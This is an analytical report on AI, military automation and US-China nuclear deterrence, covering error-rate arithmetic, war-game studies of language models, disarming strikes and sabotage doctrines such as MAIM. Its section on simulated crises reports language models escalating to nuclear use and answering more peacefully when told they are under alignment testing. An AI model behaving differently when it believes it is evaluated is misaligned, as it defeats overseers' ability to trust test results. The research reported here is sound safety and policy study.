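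Fear of being cut off is another reason to delegate. A unit that loses contact with headquarters can't wait for approval, and each country suspects the other of hiding in its networks. In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, Krause, Peh and Warren describe a war game in which some teams knew that hackers could reach their nuclear command systems. These teams turned to automation and "dead hand" orders, which tell forces to retaliate if their leaders fall silent. They gave up some safety and control to make their threats more convincing.

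The pressure to delegate is strongest in missile defence, air combat and cyber defence, where seconds can decide the result. Saving two minutes matters little in a blockade that lasts for months, or to a submarine that can hide for weeks. Delegation can also stop being worthwhile if the danger of mistakes grows. If that danger lowered each navy's score by 45 instead of 25 when both delegated, a navy whose rival had delegated would score 5 by doing the same and 10 by keeping review, even if a fight were certain. Each side would then try to delegate first, as in the earlier game of chicken.

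### How rare mistakes add up

A small error rate can produce a large risk over many encounters. Suppose that each side's software misreads one encounter in 1,000, for example by mistaking a turning aircraft for an attacking one. Over 100 encounters, the two systems make 200 readings between them. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one misreading is about 18%. If human review catches nine mistakes in ten, the error rate falls to one in 10,000, and the chance that at least one misreading gets through falls to about 2%.

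This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely. That may be wrong. The two militaries might train their software on similar images or build it on similar models, so the same unusual sight could confuse both. In the extreme case where they always misread the same encounters, the chance of any misreading over 100 encounters falls to about 10%. But each mistake then happens on both sides at once, and each side sees the other react as if to an attack. With independent errors, the chance of such a double mistake over 100 encounters is only about one in 10,000.

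Errors can also come in clusters. A system that is right 999 times in 1,000 on average might work perfectly for months and then misread ten encounters in an afternoon because of unusual weather or a new kind of decoy. A crisis is likely to bring such surprises, since forces then do things they rarely do in peacetime.

The human reviewer may not be independent either. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. If reviewers who see only what the software shows them catch three in ten mistakes instead of nine in ten, the 2% risk in the example rises to 13%.

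Most misreadings would not start a war. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The two governments argued for 11 days before China released the American crew. They had time because nobody fired after the collision. If software on both sides had treated the collision as an attack and fired in response, a second and third exchange of fire could have followed before either government heard about the first.

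### Language models in charge of imaginary crises

Researchers can't test command software in a real crisis, so they have put language models in charge of simulated ones. In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models act as leaders of rival nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five escalated early and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than aggressive ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

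That experiment had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts to play a war game in 48 teams, advising an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new AI weapon. After it misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews, they chose a response. Three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for nine.

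The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. Adding the president's instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese ships, although those instructions put protecting American lives first and included avoiding escalation. Even describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

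Those models are old, but newer ones have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model predicted its rival's move, announced its own, and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing.

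GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of games. An official who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

Payne also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident was told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a less violent choice to the top of the scale.

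The game's rules partly explain this. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained ground, and a side that gained enough ground won. Models that played to win therefore had a reason to escalate, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. Payne's results show that models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards it, but not that they would recommend it to a president.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis, and the models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, made the most threats. Another Chinese model, ERNIE, chose nuclear options least often,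 so nationality doesn't explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues did not give the scenarios to human experts, so it is unclear whether these rates are high by human standards.

Nuclear use was so much more common in Payne's games partly because each game involved many decisions. A typical game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. Even with a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision, almost half of these games would include it. The reward for escalation and the rival's own attacks could explain much of the remaining difference.

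Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in a random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the questions, it chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five tries. An officer who asked such a model for advice might be advised to make a nuclear threat or to impose a blockade, depending on chance.

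Testing may also make models look more peaceful than they are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was about 21. When he added one sentence saying this was a test of their alignment with human values, the average fell to 7, and it fell for every model. The chance of winning most influenced 17 of the 20 models without that sentence, while civilian deaths most influenced 12 with it.

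None of these experiments tested a real command system. The software in an air defence battery chooses among a few actions using radar data and doesn't play the role of a president. Even a military system built on a language model would have its own instructions, data and limits, which could make it safer or more dangerous than the original model. The experiments are most relevant to software that drafts plans and recommends options, as Agent Network might. They show that a model's advice can change because of a deadline, a sentence or chance, so a military would need to test the finished system under many conditions, including ones that don't look like tests.

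### Lessons from the 2010 flash crash

Financial markets have already had an accident in which fast programs reacted to each other. On 6 May 2010, an American investment fund set a program to sell 75,000 contracts linked to share prices, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when the market was busier and ignored price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them among themselves, trading 27,000 in 14 seconds. This made the market look busier, so the fund's program sold even faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its previous close.

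Each program followed a rule that made some sense on its own. The trouble came from how the programs interacted, which no firm could have tested fully because none had the others' programs. The problem is worse for two militaries, since each keeps its software secret from the other. If an American drone followed any aircraft that came close, and a Chinese drone turned towards any aircraft that followed it, the two could collide, even though each rule might pass every test at home.

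The market had safeguards that a naval confrontation would lack. The Chicago exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about 20 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the strangest trades. A sinking can't be undone in that way, and no one has the authority to pause the American and Chinese navies together.

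In other ways, a military flash crash would be less severe. Trading programs can make thousands of deals in a second, but ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move and carry a limited number of missiles. In 2010, many traders switched off their programs when prices looked wrong, which left fewer buyers and made the fall worse, whereas a navy that pulls back usually makes a clash less likely. The closest military match to the 2010 crash would be a contest between automated cyber defences, where nothing physical has to move.

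### Would machines be calmer than officers?

The best argument for letting machines decide is that people make terrible mistakes under stress. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft approached. The ship's computer system correctly showed it climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain ordered two missiles fired at what turned out to be an Iranian airliner, and all 290 people on board died. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can follow hundreds of aircraft at once. If software had made the decision and given enough weight to the plane's climb, those on board might have lived.

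But a machine's lack of panic helps only if it interprets the situation correctly. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. It had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could question the data in a way the computer could not. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

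Fear can also restrain people. Payne suggests that people may have avoided nuclear war since 1945 partly because the idea horrifies them, and that models may lack this restraint. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models in earlier war games, play became more "rational" but included more nuclear use. No realistic test has yet shown that AI handles a crisis better than trained officers, or reliably worse.

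The mistakes of 1983 and 1988 also suggest a safer way to use software, as a check on officers' decisions. A program on the Vincennes could have blocked the launch until someone explained why a supposedly attacking plane was climbing. Officers could check the software in turn, as Petrov did. Requiring both to agree before firing would catch many errors that either would miss alone. But it would take longer than relying on the software, so a navy that expected a faster rival to attack would be tempted to drop the requirement.

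## Would any of these leads be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival?

A government that expects to lose everything by coming second will run almost any risk to come first. Tan builds that expectation into a race model by assuming that the first state to reach AGI would dominate its rival completely and need not fear retaliation. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the winner could dominate the loser only if its AI, perhaps with help from quantum technology, let it destroy the loser's weapons or stop the loser from firing them.

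Tan also gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, D the damage if some survive and the enemy fires back, and I the cost of the attack itself. The attacker gains on average only if the value of victory, V, is high enough:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is zero. For an attack to be worthwhile, victory must be worth more than 1,000 if π is 50%, more than 111 if π is 90%, and more than about 10 if π is 99%. A country with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, keeps π close to zero. AI would have to raise π to nearly 100% before an ordinary prize justified an attack.

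### What a disarming strike would take

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and security, described three routes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or intercept the missiles after launch. It would probably need all three, because each makes up for failures in the others:

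| The attacker has to | How AI might help | How the defender can respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Find every submarine at sea** | Combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites | Quieter submarines, decoys that play submarine noises, patrols in guarded waters |
| **Find every mobile launcher** | Search images and radio intercepts faster than analysts can | Netting, tunnels, dummy trucks, short moves at night |
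| **Destroy silos and bombers before they launch** | Confuse or delay the defender's warning systems | More silos, bombers in the air, launching on warning of an attack |
| **Cut off command** | Find flaws in command software | Deep bunkers, backup networks, orders written in advance |
| **Intercept what is left** | Tell real warheads from decoys | More missiles and decoys, weapons that arrive by sea |

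Britain already has orders written in advance. Each prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the submarines carry it in a safe.

Suppose a country has 100 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 97% chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.97^100, or about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. If the attacker's missile defences stopped 80% of the surviving warheads, the chance that at least one got through would fall from 95% to 45%, so the attacker would still have a nearly even chance of losing a city.

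How a country spreads its warheads also matters. If the same 100 warheads were on ten submarines, three warheads would still survive on average, but the attacker would have a 74% chance of destroying them all and a 26% chance of facing ten or more.

### Why Fearon thinks deterrence will last

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that AI will not make such a strike reliable. His chapter appears in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

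His first reason is that nobody can rehearse the attack. If planners believe they can destroy each warhead with a probability of 0.97 but the true figure is 0.90, ten warheads out of 100 will survive instead of three, and the planners will find out only afterwards. AI could run better simulations, but people would still have to supply the assumptions. Even simple weapons can fail without realistic testing. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo that it had hardly tested with live warheads. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the Navy needed almost two years to find and fix all the faults.

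His second reason is that a defender can make its choices random. No computer can predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. In the late 1970s, the United States planned to shuffle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit all 4,600 to be sure of destroying the missiles. It dropped the plan, partly because of cost and local opposition, but the logic still holds, and decoys work in a similar way.

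Fearon also expects states to separate their nuclear command systems more completely from outside networks. They could encrypt radio orders with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold, a method that even a quantum computer could not break.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, and a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the ocean, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts nuclear strategy would be the main concern in that case.

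Fearon concludes that a huge lead in technology or wealth would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. He compares a war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

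The threat of nuclear retaliation protects Beijing and Washington better than it protects Taipei. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Such a lead could decide who controls the island, but it would not be fully decisive because the loser could still destroy the winner's cities.

### Could cheap sensors and interceptors change this?

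Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive for any country. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor for it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because much of that cost is design, testing and paperwork. A country with a large AI lead could then afford several huge projects at once.

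A fleet of radar satellites would search for moving submarines, whose surface wakes radar can sometimes detect. Lasers might find even a motionless submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target missiles that survived the first strike. Pimpale adds that accurate missiles need smaller warheads, which could reduce expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so weaken leaders' moral reluctance to attack.

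The cost figures don't quite support this argument. In Pimpale's example, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold drop would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile, and cheap decoys would then give the missile's owner the cost advantage again. Most interceptors in low orbit would also be out of range at any given moment.

Even a tenfold drop would be hard to achieve. Research, development and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending at the two American rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that it could, because a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of materials. That is plausible for some parts, but applying it to the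 whole industry is a guess.

Speed is a stronger point in Pimpale's favour. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 20 kilometres, an area of up to 1,257 square kilometres. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that finding the launcher is only part of the problem, because it will have moved by the time the warhead arrives. But a missile fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could arrive in ten minutes, which cuts the area to about 140 square kilometres. Satellites that kept watching the launcher could cut it further.

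The defender may also respond too slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines, begun in 2020, should be ready in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Defenders have fallen behind before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even then, it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

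Much therefore depends on how long an AI lead lasts compared with the time needed to build the hardware. Netting, dummy trucks and decoys take months to make, while satellites and interceptors take years and are visible once they are in orbit. If the attacker's lead were four to eight months, the rival would have equally good AI long before the attacker finished building the hardware. Pimpale's argument holds only if the lead lasts years or keeps growing, as it might if AI began to improve itself much faster in one country than in the other.

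### What quantum sensors could do to submarines

A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Navies already look for this disturbance from aircraft. Quantum sensors, which use atoms or superconducting circuits to measure magnetic fields, could detect much weaker disturbances.

But the disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so at ten times the distance it is a thousand times weaker. If today's detector finds a submarine 500 metres away, one that is a thousand times more sensitive would find it at five kilometres at best. An aircraft carrying the better detector at 400 kilometres an hour would search 4,000 square kilometres an hour. The Pacific covers about 165 million square kilometres, so one aircraft would need almost five years of continuous flying to search it once. A hundred aircraft would need 17 days, during which submarines could move into areas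 already searched.

The sea also produces magnetic signals, because waves move salt water through the Earth's magnetic field. A more sensitive instrument picks up more of this noise. AI could filter some of it out, but at long range the noise would probably limit detection before the sensor's sensitivity did.

Quantum sensors are therefore more likely to help in a narrow strait, or to confirm a contact sonar has already made, than to reveal every submarine in an ocean. They could also help submarines hide, because a submarine that can navigate accurately without satellite signals has less reason to come near the surface.

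### Why China has more reason to worry

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, about 1,770 of them on missiles or at bomber bases. China had at least 600, most of them probably in storage. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has 14 missile submarines, which can hide in two oceans. China has six, which are noisier and have to pass through narrow or shallow waters to reach the open Pacific.

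If an attacker destroyed 97% of each force, 53 of the 1,770 American warheads would survive, but only 18 of China's 600. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11. Stopping 11 would hardly matter against an attack with hundreds of warheads, but it would be more than half of China's surviving 18. A small missile defence can therefore look threatening to Chinese planners if they imagine it being used after a first strike.

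American plans give China a reason to imagine a strike on its nuclear forces. US strategy still includes attacks on enemy nuclear forces to limit the damage the United States would suffer in a nuclear war, according to the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In a recent white paper, China accused the United States of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and attack, the Arms Control Association reported. China said it was improving its early warning, the speed of its response and the ability of its forces to survive.

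The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in 1972 by signing a treaty to limit missile defences, because a side that felt protected from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, cites the treaty as proof that deterrence must be deliberately maintained. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and China was never a party to it.

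Americans disagree about how to respond to China's nuclear build-up. Kroenig and Rosenstein (2025) argue in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* that the United States now faces two nuclear equals, China and Russia, and needs more warheads ready for use. The Council on Foreign Relations has published the opposite view, that adding warheads would start a costly race in which the overstretched American arms industry would be at a disadvantage. Even if China added 400 warheads only to make sure that enough would survive an attack, Washington would still have 400 more to worry about.

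### Would a lead last, and could anyone use it?

Others doubt that an AI lead would be decisive for reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the argument that spies could soon wipe out any advantage. In the best-known example, Soviet agents passed on details of the American atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. An AI model may be easier to steal than a bomb, since a thief needs only to copy files, though running it still takes a great deal of computing power.

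The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 also shows that a lead does not always bring obedience. In 1948, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin. The Americans supplied the city by air for almost a year rather than threaten to bomb Moscow.

Armed forces can also be slow to use what they have. Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted breech-loading rifles, and many of their soldiers kept using muzzle-loaders although the better weapon was available. Fearon makes a similar point about AI, that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions that people disagree about.

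The atomic bomb may be a poor model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies build much of it and that it is hard to detect. AI also improves gradually, so there may be no single day when a country acquires it, as the United States acquired the bomb in July 1945. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

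Even if these doubts are right, AI could still weaken deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but it also says AI could make it easier to find nuclear weapons or attack command systems. It adds that the mere impression that a rival can do so might be enough to weaken deterrence.

### The missile gap and the power of a false belief

This distinction between reality and perception is central to a chapter by Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, in the same collection as Fearon's. Mueller argues that whether a country attacks depends on what its leaders believe about a technology and expect from it. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike will never work, a government that believes one could may still act out of fear.

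The missile gap of the late 1950s shows how influential such a belief can be. In 1958, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Strategists feared that it could use them in a disarming strike to destroy American bombers on their runways. Secret spy-plane photographs gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt the gap, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union and he would not publish them. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign.

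The United States built up its nuclear forces to counter Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist. The air force put a third of its bombers on alert, ready to take off within 15 minutes. The United States arranged to station missiles in Italy and Turkey, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos at home. Khrushchev later gave the missiles in Turkey as one reason for sending his own to Cuba in 1962. The false belief in a large Soviet arsenal helped create the forces and grievances behind the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, though it did not cause a war by itself.

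A similar mistake about AI would be harder to correct, because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are often unreliable, as Rendall and colleagues note. People also tend to expect more from a new technology than it delivers. Mueller adds that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, because they need investors. Chinese planners could treat American companies' exaggerated claims as evidence of what the technology will do.

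### How large is the prize?

In the race model, A is the value of coming first and B the value of coming second. Fearon's argument implies a minimum for B, because a country that can still retaliate keeps its territory and government even if it loses the race. If A − B is only 40, say, then the first-mover gain, r, is 8. With a shared risk cost, c, of 25, a state needs to be only 32% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

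But a government could think Fearon is 95% likely to be right and still race. Suppose it thinks A − B is probably 80, as in the earlier examples, but sees a 5% chance that the winner could disarm the loser, which would make A − B 1,000. Its average estimate is then 126, which raises r from 16 to just over 25. That is slightly more than c, so the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

On present evidence, the prize, A − B, is probably not that large. A lead of a few months is too short to build the satellites, drones and interceptors that a disarming strike would need, and an early codebreaking machine would not reveal where the submarines are. The prize could still be substantial in a war over Taiwan, and a much longer lead would make Pimpale's case stronger.

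American and Chinese leaders may disagree about how large the prize is. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. If so, A − B looks large in Washington and small in Beijing. But even a small prize would keep China in the race if it were sure that the United States would race.

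## How can sensible steps end in sabotage, a first strike or an accidental war?

A country that is losing a race can speed up or try to stop its rival from finishing. Sabotage or attack is most tempting to a government that thinks the winner will gain a great deal and doubts that it can win.

A government launches a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to turn against it over months or years, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. War can also start by accident, for example when a network failure is mistaken for the start of an attack.

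### Why a rising power's promises fail

A settlement that gave each side what it would have won by fighting would spare both the damage of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments that understand this still fight. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise.

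In a simplified version, two equally strong states divide stakes worth 1, such as influence over Asia, and each gets 0.5. One is about to make a breakthrough that would let it take 0.8 and leave the other with 0.2. If the other state attacks now, it stops the breakthrough and keeps its 0.5, but suffers damage worth 0.2. It attacks because the remaining 0.3 is more than the 0.2 it would get by waiting.

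War is also bad for the rising state, which ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.8 if it suffers the same damage. It would gladly promise to take only 0.6 after the breakthrough and leave its neighbour 0.4, and both would prefer that to war. But once stronger, it could take 0.8 anyway. Even if its leaders are sincere, their successors might not be, so the neighbour has good reason to refuse.

The breakthrough may never come. If p is the chance that it does, the threatened state's average payoff is 0.5 − 0.3p from waiting and 0.3 from attacking. It should therefore attack only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to succeed. In general, that chance must be greater than the payoff the state would give up by attacking a rival that was going to fail, divided by the payoff it would lose if it waited and the rival succeeded.

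German leaders reasoned this way about Russia before 1914. Russia was building railways that would let it mobilise much faster by 1917, and Helmuth von Moltke, head of the German general staff, thought war would be better sooner than later. Historians still argue about how much this fear contributed to the First World War.

The United States once considered a preventive attack on China. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear weapons programme, or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

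Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. With the earlier numbers multiplied by 100, the threatened state could fall from 50 to 20, and it would lose 20 by going to war. Its rival can offer compensation worth at most 8 points a year, perhaps in trade or technology. If the state loses all 30 points at once, compensation brings it up to only 28, less than the 30 it would have after a war. If it loses 6 points a year for five years, the rival can make up each year's loss, so attacking is not better in any year.

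Much therefore depends on how quickly AI would shift the balance of power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow quickly once AI can do AI research. The leader could then use that lead to interfere with its rival's projects and build an economic and then a military advantage. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that progress will instead come in many small steps and reach some fields long before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and new products would need factories. If he is right, no single step would be worth a war. But he accepts that a government could act rashly if it wrongly expected a sudden leap.

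In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries most about miscalculation before AGI arrives, and argues that reaching AGI sooner could make the rivalry more stable. Faster development would shorten the dangerous period, but Powell's result suggests it would also make the shift in power more abrupt and leave less time for a deal.

### When sabotage costs less than war

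A government that would never bomb its rival's data centres might still tamper with them. If the drawbacks of sabotage reduce the government's payoff by only 0.05 and it is certain to stop the breakthrough, sabotage is worthwhile when the rival's chance of success exceeds 17%, far below the two-thirds that would justify a war. If sabotage has an even chance of working, the rival's chance of success must exceed 33%.

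One precedent is Stuxnet, a computer program that wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. Iran replaced the machines and did not go to war.

But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and sabotage against a nuclear power carries a small risk of a much larger loss. If sabotage has a 2% chance of leading to a war in which the saboteur loses 10, or ten times the value of everything in dispute, its expected loss from acting rises from 0.05 to 0.25. Even if the sabotage is certain to work, the saboteur should act only if the rival would otherwise be more than 83% likely to succeed.

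Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. These payoffs are invented to show how that can happen:

| | Rival leaves it alone | Rival sabotages it |
|---|---|---|
| **State leaves its rival alone** | 10 | 2 |
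| **State sabotages its rival** | 12 | 6 |

Each state does better by sabotaging, by 2 if its rival holds back and by 4 if its rival sabotages too. Both therefore sabotage, and each gets 6 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in RAND's race model, but here the waste comes from the two states destroying each other's work.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", new arms that might follow an AGI breakthrough and that make it more dangerous to leave a rival alone. If fear of such a weapon lowers the score for leaving a rival alone by 3 points, sabotage scores 5 or 7 points higher than leaving the rival alone. Root finds that repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike also make the contest more dangerous.

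The result for repeated play is surprising, because the threat of later punishment helped sustain restraint in the earlier race example. One possible explanation is that sabotage does lasting damage. A country that loses its largest data centres this year has less to retaliate with next year, so its threats are weaker.

Root's last model adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These dangers could give the two countries a reason to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

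States can avoid mutual sabotage even in the simple game. If lost trade and diplomatic anger take 3 points from any state that sabotages its rival, sabotaging a restrained rival brings 9 points instead of 12. Leaving that rival alone brings 10, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. A state still does better to sabotage a rival that sabotages it, which makes this a coordination game. Economic ties between the United States and China may therefore protect their data centres, and cutting those ties could make sabotage more attractive.

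### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

Their reasoning starts with a government whose rival is trying to build superintelligence first. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it could dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the government has reason to stop the project. It could begin by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with the AI's training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power or cooling, and finally bomb them. A rival that expects all this has little reason to try for dominance.

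Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear which steps would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and help each other tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, which inspections could make easier.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because of timing. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but under MAIM a country has to act on an estimate, before its rival's project is finished. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes.

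False alarms could be common. Suppose 5% of a rival's large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence officers would correctly flag 80% of those, but they would also flag 10% of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They see no obvious line between acceptable progress and progress that justifies an attack. They also argue that the threat of attack would give a state a reason to hurry, since it might be able to block the attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival acted. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses Cold War logic by relying on a constant threat to attack first,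 rather than on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, to keep the peace.

If neither country can do much damage, MAIM won't deter a race, but it isn't likely to start a war either. The danger is greater if a government wrongly believes it can stop its rival with a few quick attacks. Damaging the few largest sites, rather than destroying hundreds, might set a project back by months, but the attacker would have to strike again each time the victim recovered.

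One attack may make the next one harder. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel feared would produce material for bombs. Iraq responded by expanding its weapons programme and hiding it, and inspectors discovered how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. An attack on a data centre could likewise persuade the victim to hide its next one.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the charge that MAIM is reckless. If rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance anyway, rejecting the doctrine won't remove the danger, and clear rules might reduce it. An uncertain threshold can also deter, as can the United States' long-standing refusal to say exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan. But uncertainty is safer when the threatened response comes after an attack. Under MAIM, a country could cross the line without knowing it, or its rival could attack because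 it wrongly thought the line had been crossed.

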